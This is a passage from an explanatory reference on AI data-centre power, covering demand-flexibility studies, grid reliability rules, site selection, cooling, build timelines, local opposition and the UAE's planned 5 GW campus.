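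The researchers also moved work between two Oracle data centres, in Ashburn, Virginia, and Chicago, each with a 60 kW cluster of 80 H100 GPUs. They lowered the power limit of the Ashburn GPUs to 375 watts each over 15 minutes and held it there for three hours. About 10% of the requests moved to Chicago, where power use rose by 3.1 kW. In Ashburn, the average wait for the start of an answer grew by about 30 milliseconds, which few users would notice. Williams and colleagues call the requests live traffic, although a benchmarking tool generated them.

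These are good results, but most of the authors work for Emerald AI, the company that makes the software. A 1 GW site is more than 7,000 times larger than the London cluster, and its operator would have to coordinate the chips with cooling and other power equipment. Even if a large site could match the 40% reduction, that would cover between 50 and 73 of the 85 hours in the Duke estimate, and batteries or generators would have to cover the rest.

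### What the planning models of 2026 add

In *To Defer or To Shift?*, Chen and Zheng (2026) criticise the Duke estimate for leaving out how power flows through the network. Their model finds the lowest-cost way to add and run power plants while keeping every line within its limit. Data centres in the model can delay work or move it to another location. Chen and Zheng tried the model on two standard test grids, a small one with 14 buses (points where lines, power plants or customers connect) and a simplified version of the western American grid with 240.

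Their main result is that flexible data centres can reduce grid investment and operating costs by 3% to 21%. In the detailed results, however, the 21% figure refers to new generating capacity on the 14-bus grid. In one extreme case that produced it, data centres used one and a half times as much power as all other customers and could move 60% of their load.

When the lines were more congested, flexibility sometimes increased the need for power plants. In one case, investment rose by 7.1% while total cost fell by 3.5%, because moving the computing made it worthwhile to build more cheap generation. On the 240-bus grid, allowing delays of more than three hours brought almost no further benefit. This fits the short average cuts in the Duke estimate, but the model optimistically assumes that planners know each hour's demand in advance.

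Butt and colleagues examine, from the developer's perspective, how small a grid connection a site could manage with. Their example is a data centre in Houston with 100 MW of IT equipment and a peak facility demand of 87.9 MW. If 5% of its load can wait for up to an hour, the site needs a connection of only 85.0 MW, a reduction of 3.3%, without buying any equipment. Spending $100 million on solar panels and batteries raises the reduction to about 6%, or to 13.3% if the site's demand rises and falls with business hours. For their main results, they deliberately make cautious assumptions about solar power, pairing each month's highest demand with its dullest day.

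These savings are small because the model shrinks the connection for the whole year and still requires the site to finish all its work. A data centre that runs near full power day and night has few quiet hours to move jobs into. It would gain much more from a full-sized connection that the grid operator could cut for a few dozen hours a year.

Delaying some work did reduce the need for batteries in the Houston example. With a $10 million budget, the best combination of solar panels and storage needed 15.3 MWh of batteries if none of the work could wait, but only 4.9 MWh if 5% could wait for an hour.

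Fatima and Li (2026), in *Unlocking AI Data Center Interconnection Capacity*, examined flexibility on both the grid and data-centre sides of the connection. They modelled one day on a local distribution network with 116 buses. At a weak point, the existing wires could support a data centre with about 10.5 MW of IT equipment.

| What changes | IT capacity at the weak point |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.5–10.6 MW |
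| The data centre delays 5% of its work by up to three hours and uses part of its backup battery | 10.7–11.2 MW |
| The utility reroutes power and adjusts voltage | 14.9–15.4 MW |
| Both | 15.3–16.0 MW |

Nearly all of the utility's gain came from opening and closing switches so that another substation supplied part of the area. The data centre's flexibility added only 2.1% to 5.4%. At two other connection points, rerouting gave no measurable gain because the local wires were not the main limit. The network is synthetic and the site is much smaller than a gigawatt campus, so the percentages will not apply to a transmission grid. Still, the model shows why a developer needs a study of the particular connection point as well as a regional estimate.

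### Why many operators still want firm power

At the 0.25% rate, a 1 GW site would lose $25 million to $30 million of computing a year, based on the revenue estimated earlier. That is a small fraction of the cost of opening a year late, so the objection that chips are too expensive to leave idle, because they cost far more than the electricity they use, is weak at this rate. At a 5% rate the loss would be $500 million to $600 million a year, which a developer might still accept for a few years.

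Payments for reducing demand used to be too low to interest data centres, but this has changed in PJM. At the 2024/25 capacity price, a megawatt of demand that could be cut on request was worth at most $10,600 a year. At the latest price it is worth up to $119,000, compared with $25,000 to $30,000 in lost revenue at the 0.25% rate. This leaves out the cost of disappointing customers, which could be much larger.

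Many data centres promise their customers a certain speed and availability, and pay penalties if they fall short. In a building with several tenants, the owner controls the power supply while the tenants control the computers, so they have to agree on who slows down and who receives the payment. Someone using an AI system to write code on a hot afternoon will not want to wait until the evening. Such delays could become a bigger problem if inference takes a larger share of AI computing, as Smith and colleagues expect. Sending requests to another region helps only if that region has spare chips and is not in the same heatwave.

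Bitcoin miners show that large computing sites can cut their demand when they have an incentive. ERCOT has more than 750 MW of mining load registered as load it can control. One company at times cut its demand by 95%, and in one month it earned more from these reductions than from mining. Miners are only a partial guide to AI data centres, though, because they can stop for an hour without keeping customers waiting for an answer.

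Grid operators worry that the reduction may not happen when they need it. If a utility skips an upgrade because a 1 GW site has promised to cut 300 MW, a software failure on the hottest day of the decade could overload the remaining lines. Williams and colleagues say planners assume firm demand in their studies because they lack data on how flexible large computing sites are. A five-day trial on 96 chips cannot fill that gap. Operators will reasonably want repeated full-scale tests, independent meters and penalties for failure. They also need a way to disconnect the site if it does not respond, which Texas already requires for new large customers.

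### Power swings and sudden disconnections

A data centre's demand can also change without anyone requesting it. The rapid swings during training, described at the start, can make the voltage fluctuate for nearby customers. They are more dangerous if they repeat at close to a rate at which the grid's generators naturally oscillate against each other. Each swing then amplifies that oscillation, which can spread far from the site.

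Some grid operators limit how fast a customer may change its demand. Song and colleagues report limits of 10 MW a minute in Alberta and 60 MW a minute in Denmark. If a 1 GW site matched the London test and cut 30% in 40 seconds, its demand would fall at 450 MW a minute. The rules therefore have to distinguish an emergency cut ordered by the grid operator from an uncontrolled swing. They also have to govern the return to full power, because many sites resuming work at once could cause a new problem.

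The other hazard starts with an ordinary fault, such as lightning striking a transmission line. Voltage drops across the area for a fraction of a second until protective equipment isolates the fault. Data centres detect the drop and switch to backup power to protect their computers. If dozens of sites switch at once, the sudden surplus of generation pushes up the grid's frequency and voltage. If these rise too far, power plants may also disconnect to protect themselves.

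*FERC Order RD26-7-000*, by the consultancy DNV, reports that a transmission disturbance in northern Virginia caused about 1,500 MW of data-centre demand to disconnect. That is more than the output of a large nuclear reactor. DNV also reports that more than 3 GW disconnected from PJM's grid in July 2026 when data centres switched to backup power. Neither event caused widespread outages, but the amount of demand that could disconnect at once grows as more sites open close together.

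The usual remedy is a ride-through requirement, which obliges a customer to stay connected during brief voltage drops. A site can meet it with better power supplies and less sensitive settings. According to Song and colleagues, grid operators in Texas, Alberta, Denmark, the Netherlands and France have such rules, but PJM does not. Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *FERC Orders New Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Other Computational Loads* (2026) explains that ERCOT also requires detailed dynamic models to check that data centres can comply.

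### FERC's order of July 2026

On 16 July 2026, four weeks after its orders on connection rules, FERC addressed these risks by directing NERC to file one or more new or revised reliability standards by 31 December 2026 (*Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration*, 2026). According to National Law Review's *FERC Directs NERC To File Reliability Standards That Apply To Data Centers* (2026), the standards must cover "computational loads", meaning the power demand of servers, storage and networking equipment.

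NERC had already planned to finish by the same date, but the order makes that target an obligation. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Directs NERC to Submit Rules Addressing Risks* (2026) explains that FERC wanted more certainty than a voluntary timetable could give.

The order does not yet require data centres to do anything. Snell & Wilmer's *FERC Moves to Bring Data Centers and Other Computational Loads* says the new standards and registration rules will determine who has to comply. FERC's *Summaries July 2026 Commission Meeting* (2026) gives the same December deadline for NERC's proposed registration criteria. The criteria matter because NERC's standards apply to registered companies, and separate companies may own a large site's building, power equipment and chips. FERC also has to approve the standards before they become mandatory, so data centres may open in early 2027 before any national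 ride-through rule applies to them.

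## How gigawatt sites are chosen and built

The site largely determines which of these ways of getting power a developer can use. One county may have a substation with spare capacity, another a gas pipeline, and a third neither. Powell and colleagues count the speed of construction and connection among the most important factors in choosing a site.

### Which criteria can rule out a site

Powell and colleagues compared locations by scoring each state on its electricity price, its average internet speed and how often its customers lose power. They then mapped the scores along with existing data centres. Northern Virginia has by far the most data centres, and it has cheap power, plenty of fibre and little dangerous weather.

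The map is a poor guide to choosing a gigawatt site, though it is a reasonable first look. State averages don't show whether a particular substation has spare capacity, and none of the three scores measures the time to connect. Indiana scores badly, yet Amazon has built one of the world's largest AI data centres there for Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Powell and colleagues acknowledge that land prices and taxes may matter as much as the factors they mapped.

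A developer can instead rule out unworkable sites, then compare the costs of the rest. The costs below are rough calculations for 1 GW of IT power. They use the split in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, $26 billion for computing equipment and $12 billion for construction and land.

| Criterion | Can it rule out a site? | Cost of a worse site |
|---|---|---|
| Date of first power | Yes, if neither the grid nor an on-site plant can deliver in time | $10–12 billion in revenue for each year of delay |
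| Land | Yes, if the plot is too small or floods | $24 million for 1,200 acres at $20,000 an acre |
| Permits and zoning | Yes | Mostly delay |
| Gas pipeline | Only if the site needs its own gas plant | Depends on the distance |
| Water | Only with evaporative cooling | More electricity for cooling |
| Fibre | Rarely | $5 million for 50 miles at $100,000 a mile |
| Labour | Rarely | $1.2 billion if construction costs 10% more |
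| Taxes | No | $1.6 billion for a 6% sales tax on the computers |
| Distance to users | Rarely | About 16 milliseconds of extra delay for every 1,000 miles |

Taxes matter more than the price of electricity here. An extra $10 per MWh costs $88 million a year, as calculated earlier, and would take almost 18 years to add up to the sales tax. Many states exempt data-centre equipment from this tax, and a state that does not is at a serious disadvantage.

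Finding workers is mainly a problem during construction, because a finished data centre needs few staff. At Stargate's site in Abilene, about 2,000 people were working each day in March 2025, and the developer Crusoe (2025) expected nearly 5,000. A small town may not have enough electricians or enough housing for the workers. Distance to users hardly matters for training, and a network delay of 16 milliseconds is small for a chatbot that takes seconds to answer. In some countries, developers also have to consider the risk of military attack.

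Sites that open quickly often benefit from work done before the project began. At Abilene, Lancium found the land and arranged the power, while Crusoe constructed the buildings, according to Robb (2025), in *Stargate Attracts More Funding for Texas-Sized AI Factory*. Crusoe says low-carbon energy was a major factor in choosing the site, but the existing 200 MW substation probably mattered more for speed, because it could supply the first two buildings. Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin is on land once meant for a factory for the electronics maker Foxconn, according to Baxtel, a data-centre directory.

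### Cooling with water or with electricity

Almost all the electricity that enters a data centre turns into heat. In an evaporative system, warm water runs through cooling towers, where some of it evaporates and carries the heat away. A closed-loop system recirculates the same water and uses fans and chillers to pass the heat to the outside air. It consumes almost no water but needs more electricity, especially on hot days.

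Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, uses evaporative cooling. One building has seven cooling towers, which Epoch AI estimates can together remove 210 MW of heat. Evaporating a kilogram of water absorbs about 2.4 megajoules, so at full load the towers would evaporate around 87 litres a second, or 2 million US gallons a day. The permit lists a flow of 144,480 gallons a minute circulating through the towers, of which about 1% evaporates.

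The Stargate site in Shackelford County, Texas, will use closed-loop cooling. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) estimates that its 1.4 GW of IT equipment will need about 2 GW of facility power. The table compares this with the power needed by a site of the same size with evaporative cooling, assuming the peak PUE of 1.2 that Epoch AI uses for companies such as Google.

| For 1.4 GW of IT power | Evaporative | Closed loop |
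|---|---|---|
| Peak facility power | 1.7 GW | 2.0 GW |
| Water evaporated in a day at full load | 13 million gallons | Almost none |

The closed loop saves as much water as about 44,000 American households use, but needs roughly 300 MW more power at the peak. With a fixed supply of 2 GW, an evaporative site could run 19% more computers than a closed-loop one. This comparison probably overstates the extra power needed, because companies such as Google also run unusually efficient buildings. Generating the extra electricity may also use some water.

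At least six of the seven American Stargate sites use closed-loop cooling, which saves water but uses more electricity, even though power is scarce. Epoch AI thinks this choice will raise costs but save time, because water use is one of the public's main objections. Amazon's Indiana site instead blows outside air through its buildings, which may become harder as engineers pack more power into each rack.

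### Why training favours one site, and when it can be split

The most common way to divide training between sites is to give each one a full copy of the model and different data. After each step, the sites combine their gradients, which are numbers showing how to adjust each parameter. Then they update their copies and start the next step.

A model with one trillion parameters has one trillion gradients. At 2 bytes each, they take up 2 terabytes, or 16 terabits. A link carrying 100 terabits per second in each direction could exchange them between two sites in 0.16 seconds, before overheads.

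How much this matters depends on how long a training step takes. Suppose each of the two sites has one building like those at Abilene, with the computing power of 127,000 H100s, and the chips achieve 40% of their theoretical speed. Training takes about six calculations per parameter for each token, a small piece of text. The calculations for a step of 60 million tokens would then take the two sites about 1.8 seconds.

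| Speed of the link | Time to exchange gradients | Share of the 1.8-second calculation |
|---|---|---|
| 100 terabits per second | 0.16 seconds | 9% |
| 10 terabits per second | 1.6 seconds | 89% |
| 1 terabit per second | 16 seconds | Almost nine times as long |

The fastest link would slow training by at most 9%, and by less if the sites send some gradients while still calculating others. The slowdown would be greater at larger sites, because they finish the calculation sooner. With eight buildings at each site and the same amount of data, the calculation would take 0.22 seconds and the exchange nearly as long. Many recent models also use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, which shortens the calculation without reducing the number of gradients. Developers can compensate by processing more data in each step or exchanging gradients less often, but beyond a certain point the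 model learns less from the same data.

Some exchanges between chips are much harder to run across sites. If a model is too large for one group of chips, engineers split each of its layers among many chips, which then share results several times per layer. A model with 100 layers and four exchanges in each would need 400 exchanges per step. Light takes at least 5 milliseconds to travel 670 miles through a fibre, so the delays would total at least 2 seconds per step even if the link had unlimited capacity. Those chips therefore need to be in the same building or very close together.

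Training at one large site avoids the cost of long-distance network links and the risk that a link fault will stop the run. Splitting the run across sites makes sense when no single location can supply enough power soon enough. In October 2025, Epoch AI described how a 10 GW training run could work across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. Each site would need about 830 MW, close to the size of today's largest sites. Epoch AI still expected developers to build sites of several gigawatts first.

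Microsoft is preparing to train models across sites. It has built Fairwater data centres in Wisconsin and near Atlanta, about 670 miles apart, and a dedicated network to connect them. By June 2026, the Wisconsin site had 369 MW of IT power, and Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* gives 636 MW for the Atlanta site. Together they have just over 1 GW of IT power and more computing capacity than Abilene. OpenAI probably uses both sites, but it is unclear how often a single model trains across the two.

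### How long three American sites took

The dates below come mostly from Epoch AI's records, which combine satellite images with permits and company statements. Capacities are IT power.

| Site | Land clearing began | First buildings in operation | Later capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | May 2024 | September 2025, 103 MW (16 months) | 824 MW in November 2026, estimated (29 months) |
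| Amazon's New Carlisle, Indiana | February 2024 | June 2025, 398 MW (16 months) | 1,037 MW in October 2026, estimated (32 months) |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | July 2023 | April 2026, 369 MW (33 months) | 2,263 MW in May 2028, projected (58 months) |

Abilene has the best public schedule to compare with actual progress. In March 2025, Crusoe expected to energise the first two buildings by mid-2025 and finish all eight in mid-2026. Cleanview dates the first 200 MW to September 2025, about three months late. A year later, Oracle said it had delivered six buildings with 618 MW, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*. Epoch AI estimates that the last two opened around 1 November 2026, which would be about four months late, but Oracle had given no date for them. Crusoe (2026) had already moved its completion target to the end of 2026.

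These delays are modest for such a large project, but Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* cites reporting that problems with power and cooling equipment took the site offline for days at a time in its first winter. In March 2026, OpenAI dropped the planned expansion that would have brought the site to more than 2 GW. Microsoft took over the adjacent 900 MW project.

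Microsoft opened the first building at Fairwater Wisconsin in April 2026, close to the early 2026 date it had promised, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft announces 'world's most powerful' AI data center*. Projections for the later phases have changed more. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Microsoft's Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* projected 3.3 GW by late 2027. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* now projects 2.263 GW by May 2028. Much of the apparent reduction may come from counting IT power instead of facility power, but the date is also about half a year later.

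Companies often report shorter building times because they start counting later. DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025) reports that seven buildings at New Carlisle were running within seven months of construction starting in September 2024. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* counts 16 months because it starts with land clearing in February. Similarly, Cleanview gives 12 months for Abilene's first buildings, counting from September 2024, when the structures began to rise. DataCenterNews also called New Carlisle fully operational in October 2025, when only seven of its 30 planned buildings were running.

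Construction at the sites Epoch AI tracks has taken from just over a year to about 3.6 years, according to GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026). The first few hundred megawatts can come online within a year and a half of land clearing. A full gigawatt takes longer. Even New Carlisle needed 32 months, and a site with a slower power supply could need many more.

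### How Epoch AI estimates a site's power

Large AI data centres are hard to hide because of their cooling equipment. Epoch AI's analysts identify the type of cooling in satellite images, then count the units and measure the fans. They use a statistical model based on hundreds of commercial products to convert these measurements into cooling capacity, and calculate IT power from that. The analysts then compare the result with permits for backup generators, company statements and, if known, the number of chips.

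Figures from six sources for facility power per building at Abilene ranged from 139 to 190 MW. Epoch AI settled on 147 MW, which gives about 1.2 GW for all eight buildings, the total Crusoe announced.

Judging by product specifications, a cooling estimate could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. The model's results have been between 77% and 118% of other reference values, but Epoch AI adjusted the model using the same reference data, so errors at new sites may be larger. Overall, Epoch AI estimates that its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. A site listed at 500 MW of IT power would then usually have between 360 and 700 MW.

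Misidentifying the equipment can cause much larger errors. Epoch AI once mistook air-cooled equipment at Fairwater Wisconsin for cooling towers and got an unrealistic estimate of 1.5 GW for the building. Amazon's standard buildings have no visible outdoor cooling, so the model does not work for them.

Opening dates are also uncertain, because a building can look finished before its computers work. The analysts use clues such as a full car park, which suggests that a building is already running. They may also assume that a building opens about five months after its roof is complete. In April 2026, they estimated that Abilene had four buildings operating. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that they halved that estimate after Oracle reported only 200 MW. The records are therefore more reliable for construction progress than for opening dates. They also cover only about 46% of the world's AI computing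 capacity, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%.

### Local opposition

Zoning and building permits are mostly local decisions in the United States, and many residents want their officials to refuse them. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* counted at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed in the first three months of 2026. The research group counted 45 projects worth $68 billion in the second quarter, according to Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion*. The number of opposition groups rose from 396 to 833 in the first quarter (Fortune, 2026), but only to 843 in the second.

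Local bans and temporary pauses have also spread quickly. Chang (2026), in *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans*, reports more than 300 since 2023, most from 2026. In September, the research firm SemiAnalysis was tracking over 400 local measures. Most are pauses because a permanent ban on a legal business would probably fail in court, as Legal 500's *Data Centers And Local Moratoria* (2026) explains. Some towns pause water or sewer connections instead of building permits.

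Voters favoured tighter controls in 46 of the 47 local ballot measures on data centres decided by 4 November 2026 (Greenwood, 2026, *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*). Many of the November measures capped a site's power demand, typically at 25 MW (National Law Review, *Data Centers on the Ballot*). A 1 GW campus would draw 40 times that much.

Residents most often object to higher electricity bills, water use, noise, pollution and the loss of farmland. Lorraine McAvoy, a resident quoted by Fortune, said that the cost of new infrastructure "goes to the people, the consumers of the utility." Secrecy makes residents more distrustful. One AI project used 29 million gallons of water over 15 months before low water pressure alerted its neighbours. That is about 64,000 gallons a day, far less than a large site with evaporative cooling can use, but it was evidently too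 much for the local pipes. La Nación's *California cities pull the plug on data centers* reports that some opponents also fear AI will take their jobs.

Developers reply that newer designs use little water. Microsoft compares its latest design's water use to a restaurant's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, says that 38,000 ChatGPT queries use as much water as growing one almond. Microsoft's comparison is more useful to a town, which has to supply the whole site however little each query uses. The utility Entergy says that Meta's payments for a 7 GW supply in Louisiana will save other customers $20 billion on their bills over 20 years. Entergy has an interest in the deal, and the savings depend on Meta using and paying for that power for decades.

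Developers also promise tax revenue and jobs. Abilene's development agency estimated that the first phase of Stargate would bring about $1 billion in economic benefits over 20 years, or about $50 million a year. The project's first two buildings cost nearly $8 billion, including their computers. An industry coalition compares data centres with railways and highways, but this argument about national benefits does little to address the concerns of people who live beside the turbines.

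So far, the bans have affected construction much less than their number suggests. SemiAnalysis checked them against individual projects and found only three likely delays, totalling 2.3 GW, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. The affected areas had about 21 GW of planned projects, and the firm expected 38 GW to open nationwide in 2027. Most pauses stop new applications but leave existing approvals in place, and short ones may end before a project needs its next permit. Michigan's 45 pauses affect almost no planned capacity. Location also limits the bans' effect, since most are in metropolitan areas while two thirds of new facilities are going elsewhere (Tilton, 2026, *Most Data Center Bans Are in Metro Areas*).

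The two sets of figures differ partly because Data Center Watch counts projects that any kind of local opposition has blocked or delayed, while SemiAnalysis looked only at formal pauses. The $198 billion from the first two quarters represents about 5 GW at Epoch AI's prices if it includes chips, but could represent more than 16 GW if it covers only construction. Some of those projects might never have found power or tenants even without opposition, and others will still open after a delay.

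SemiAnalysis may also be too optimistic about 2027. Its 38 GW figure is more than all the AI capacity Epoch AI counted worldwide at the end of 2025, and equipment shortages could delay many of the projects before a ban does. Its count of delays excludes the effect of the Texas governor's order to stop environmental permits for data centres. State pauses are a more serious threat than local ones because a developer cannot avoid them by moving to the next county. A SemiAnalysis analyst said the firm would worry about a strict state pause that also blocked off-grid projects.

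## The Emirati and Saudi projects: plans, power and chips

Queues, permits and local bans in the United States made the Gulf states look attractive to AI companies. In Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*, Aaron Bartnick, a technology official in the Biden White House, describes the Gulf's offer as "abundant capital, cheap energy and easy construction." The United Arab Emirates (UAE) plans a 5 GW campus, and Saudi Arabia's state-backed company Humain plans more than 6 GW of data centres.

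The Emirati and Saudi governments can pay for much of their projects from oil and gas wealth. They can also provide very large plots, such as the 10 square miles of desert set aside for the Emirati campus.

Their other advantage is planning. In Abu Dhabi, the state company EWEC forecasts demand and buys the output of new power plants, and another state company, TAQA, owns the transmission grid. The government can therefore plan a data centre, its power plants and the lines between them as one project. In PJM's region, no single body plans power plants and customer connections together.

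Christian Bruch, the head of Siemens Energy, has said that Saudi Arabia could supply power to AI data centres faster than the United States for similar reasons, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia’s AI race puts power infrastructure to the test*. His company sells turbines to Saudi Arabia, which gives him an interest in making this claim, and neither country has yet opened a gigawatt AI site that would confirm it.

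### The 5 GW campus and its first gigawatt

President Trump and the UAE's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan, unveiled the UAE-US AI Campus in Abu Dhabi in May 2025. The UAE Embassy's *UAE, US Presidents attend unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes 5 GW of capacity for American cloud companies and other large firms, with power from nuclear, solar and gas. Stargate UAE is the first 1 GW of the campus, and its first two buildings will have a combined 200 MW.

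Press and industry reports often confuse these projects with other deals. Arab News' *Oil to algorithms* puts the cost of Stargate UAE at $500 billion, which is the figure for OpenAI's whole American programme. Wood Mackenzie's *UAE data centre power demand to double by 2030* calls Stargate UAE a $1.5 billion joint venture between Microsoft and the Emirati company G42, but Microsoft invested that sum in G42 itself. Microsoft's own 200 MW expansion in the UAE, described in Chambers' *Power Generation, Transmission and Distribution 2026* (2026), is separate from the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE.

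| Role in Stargate UAE | Company |
|---|---|
| Leads the project | G42, controlled by Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother |
| Builds the data centres | Khazna, a subsidiary of G42 |
| Owns the chips | Probably G42 |
| Operates the cluster | OpenAI and Oracle, under the 2025 plan |
| Uses the computing | OpenAI, as the intended first tenant |
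| Supplies chips and network equipment | NVIDIA and Cisco |

The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) puts the cost of the first gigawatt at $30 billion. Epoch AI's usual estimate for a site of this size is $37.9 billion.

### How far construction has got

According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, land clearing began in June 2025. A satellite image from 16 November 2025 shows the first two buildings partly finished and no clear sign of any others. A reporter who visited a few weeks later saw cranes above long, low buildings (Al Attar 2025, *Oil-rich UAE turns to AI to grease economy*).

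Epoch AI's update of 18 November 2026 still lists 0 MW in operation at the Abu Dhabi site. This is weak evidence that nothing was running, because the latest image was then a year old. Epoch AI expects the first 200 MW in December 2026, partly by comparison with a similar data centre in the emirate of Ajman, which is more than a year late and due the same month. In November 2025 the Abu Dhabi buildings looked three to six months behind the Ajman one but were going up faster.

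Khazna's own date is consistent with this. In September 2026 the company still planned to deliver the first 200 MW in the fourth quarter, according to Prensa Libre's *Medio Oriente mantiene su apuesta por los centros de datos*. "Deliver" could mean handing over finished buildings before all the computers are working, so an announcement in December would not necessarily mean that 200 MW of AI computing was running.

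Even if the buildings open in December, they will have taken 18 months from land clearing, compared with 16 months for the first buildings at Abilene and New Carlisle. Easy permits have not made construction faster than at the quickest American sites, although the Emirati crews had to work through a war.

Epoch AI's date for the full gigawatt, around January 2028, is much less certain. It assumes that work on eight more buildings would start over several months from December 2025 and take about a year and a half each, so the last would have had to start by about July 2026. By September, officials were reportedly planning to spread the later phases of the campus across several locations because of the Iran war, which makes January 2028 look optimistic.

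The project may also lack its main tenant. In September 2026, the Wall Street Journal (carried by Hindustan Times) reported that OpenAI had not signed a lease and that its deal to take 20% of the campus appeared to have stalled. The campus has reportedly stopped using the Stargate name for its first phase, and OpenAI has withdrawn from some other Stargate sites abroad. OpenAI says it is making good progress in the UAE. By early November it had signed agreements in Abu Dhabi on energy, investment and public services (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*), but these are a much weaker commitment than leasing a gigawatt of capacity.

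G42 could probably find other users for 200 MW. Microsoft is its largest customer and has a seat on its board, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Arrives in the Middle East*. In October 2025 G42 was also in advanced talks with Google and several chip companies about joining the campus (Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025)). Filling 5 GW would be harder. Winston Ma, an AI investor who teaches at New York University, told Prensa Libre that without long-term commitments from large Western companies, such projects could end up as buildings full of unused servers.

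### How much power the campus would need

The UAE used about 173 TWh of electricity in 2025, of which data centres used 3 TWh, according to Wood Mackenzie.

| Stage | Electricity in a year at full power | Share of the UAE's 2025 demand |
|---|---|---|
| First 200 MW | 1.8 TWh | 1% |
| Stargate UAE, 1 GW | 8.8 TWh | 5% |
| Whole campus, 5 GW | 43.8 TWh | 25% |

*UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026) also puts the campus at a quarter of current demand, as in the last row. The table treats the announced sizes as facility power, but Epoch AI counts Stargate UAE as 1 GW of IT power. If so, the campus would need additional power for cooling and losses.

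Heat makes that extra amount hard to predict. Arab News cites researchers at a Saudi university who say that in summers of 45 to 50°C, cooling can take 35% to 40% of the electricity in a data centre with conventional air-cooled chillers. Only 600 to 650 MW of a 1 GW supply would reach the computers. Liquid cooling uses much less electricity. The developer of a planned site in Al Ain, in the emirate of Abu Dhabi, expects 160 to 170 MW of a 200 MW supply to reach its servers, using a closed loop that consumes no water. That is a PUE of about 1.2, but Epoch AI's peak-load figure of 1.4 is probably a safer assumption for a desert afternoon.

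Wood Mackenzie expects all Emirati data centres to use just over 6 TWh in 2030. This is less than Stargate UAE alone would use at full power, so the firm evidently expects the cluster to be unfinished or lightly used by then, and it almost certainly doesn't expect the rest of the campus to be running.

### Where the power would come from

Barakah, the UAE's only nuclear plant, has four reactors with a total capacity of 5.6 GW, so the full campus would need roughly its entire output. The plant supplies about a quarter of the country's electricity, according to ORF Middle East's *The UAE's Pivot from Oil Power to AI Hub*, and that power already goes to homes, offices and factories. If the campus took it, other plants would have to supply those users instead, mostly by burning gas.

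New supply is more useful. Masdar, a state-owned renewable energy company, and EWEC are building a solar project with 5.2 GW of panels and 19 gigawatt-hours (GWh) of batteries. It is meant to deliver 1 GW day and night from 2027. The energy minister said a round-the-clock solar project would supply the region's largest data centre, Gulf Today reported in December 2025.

The figures are plausible. If the panels average a quarter of their maximum output, as assumed earlier for a sunny place, they produce about 31 GWh a day. Supplying a constant 1 GW takes 24 GWh a day, and storing power for the night might lose another 2 or 3 GWh. This leaves a margin of around 15%. Full batteries could carry the load for 19 hours, more than enough for any night.

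At the panel and battery prices used earlier in this reference, the project would cost about $7.2 billion, less than a fifth of the cost of a 1 GW data centre. Supplying 5 GW this way would take 26 GW of panels and 95 GWh of batteries. The UAE expects to have just over 22 GW of clean power of all kinds by 2031, according to The National's *UAE's clean energy capacity to exceed 22GW by 2031* (2025). Solar can therefore supply most of the first gigawatt, but the later ones will probably depend heavily on gas.

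Abu Dhabi is already adding a 1 GW gas plant at Al Dhafra. It will use open-cycle turbines, which start quickly but waste their exhaust heat, so they suit evenings, cloudy weather and breakdowns better than constant running. ADNOC Gas, a state-controlled producer, estimates that 5 GW of data centres would need an extra 1 billion cubic feet of gas a day (PE Media Network's *UAE studies AI power needs as high gas demand strains energy mix*). New gas plants also need turbines from the same few manufacturers that supply American developers, and Siemens Energy's sales pipeline extends through 2032.

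The Gulf's power systems are among the most heat-stressed in the world, according to the energy publication MEES. Air conditioning drives national demand to its yearly peak on summer afternoons, when a data centre's own cooling also uses the most power. In winter, many gas plants run much less. A campus that could cut its demand during the hottest hours would therefore need fewer new plants, as in the American studies of flexible demand.

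A company in the UAE has few ways to arrange its own clean power. In the United States, it could sign a 15-year power purchase agreement, which a developer can use to finance a new wind or solar farm, but UAE regulations do not allow this. Operators can buy renewable certificates or install rooftop panels, but Dubai caps a rooftop system at about 2 MW a plot and Abu Dhabi's scheme allows up to 5 MW. Larger private plants have to be on site or directly connected to the customer.

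Nicolas Groues of Wood Mackenzie calls this a gap in "policy, not engineering." It matters less for Stargate UAE, because the government is buying huge amounts of solar power anyway. A foreign company without such political support has to take the power the state offers, and may struggle to show that its data centre has added any clean energy to the grid.

The Al Ain project will show how quickly an ordinary site can connect. Its developer is working with TAQA on a substation and hopes to receive first power in mid-2027 and begin operating in 2028, according to Al Bayan's *«سينتكس» تخطط لمجمع ذكاء اصطناعي بسعة 200 ميجاواط في العين*. This would be very quick by American standards. As of December 2026, however, work on the substation had not started and no customer had signed a binding contract. Both were milestones for the next 12 months.

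### How the UAE got permission to buy chips

The campus needs American chips as well as power, and the UAE cannot buy them without US government approval. The United States has required export licences for the most advanced chips because it fears they could help China's military or AI companies. The UAE has close ties with both countries, and China is its largest trading partner. Emirati officials began lobbying for more chips in the last two years of the Biden administration.

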